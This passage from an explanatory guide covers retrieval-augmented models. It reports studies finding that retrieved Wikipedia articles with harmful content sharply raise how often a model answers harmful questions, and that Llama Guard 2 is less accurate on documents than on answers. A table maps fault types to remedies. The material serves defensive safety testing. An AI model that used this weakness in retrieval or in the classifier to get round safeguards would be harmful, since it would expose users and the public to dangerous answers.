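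The two studies used different models, documents and judges, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both found that documents containing a harmful answer greatly increase the risk, and in both, those documents came from Wikipedia. In the 2026 tests, the share of harmful questions that Qwen answered accurately rose from 15.9% to 82.9% when it had the right article. An operator that adds retrieval should therefore rerun its safety tests and keep a harm classifier on the answers, even if it trusts the documents. It can also scan the documents, but An and colleagues caution that Llama Guard 2 is less accurate on them because it was trained mainly on answers.

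### Matching the method to the fault

The table lists the method to try first for each kind of fault.

| Fault | First thing to try |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact, or the fact has changed | Retrieval |
| The search finds nothing useful | A check on the documents, then a new search or no answer |
| The model misreads a good document | A groundedness classifier, then repair |
| The document is wrong or out of date | Correcting the collection |
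| The model makes a mistake in mathematics or code | A verifier or software tests that choose among several attempts |
| The answer is toxic, dangerous or reveals private data | A harm classifier |

An operator can find out which fault is most common by reading a sample of wrong answers alongside the documents the model received. If the documents usually lack the answer, a better search will probably help more than a better checker. If they usually contain it, the operator should look at how the model uses them, and a groundedness classifier becomes more worthwhile.
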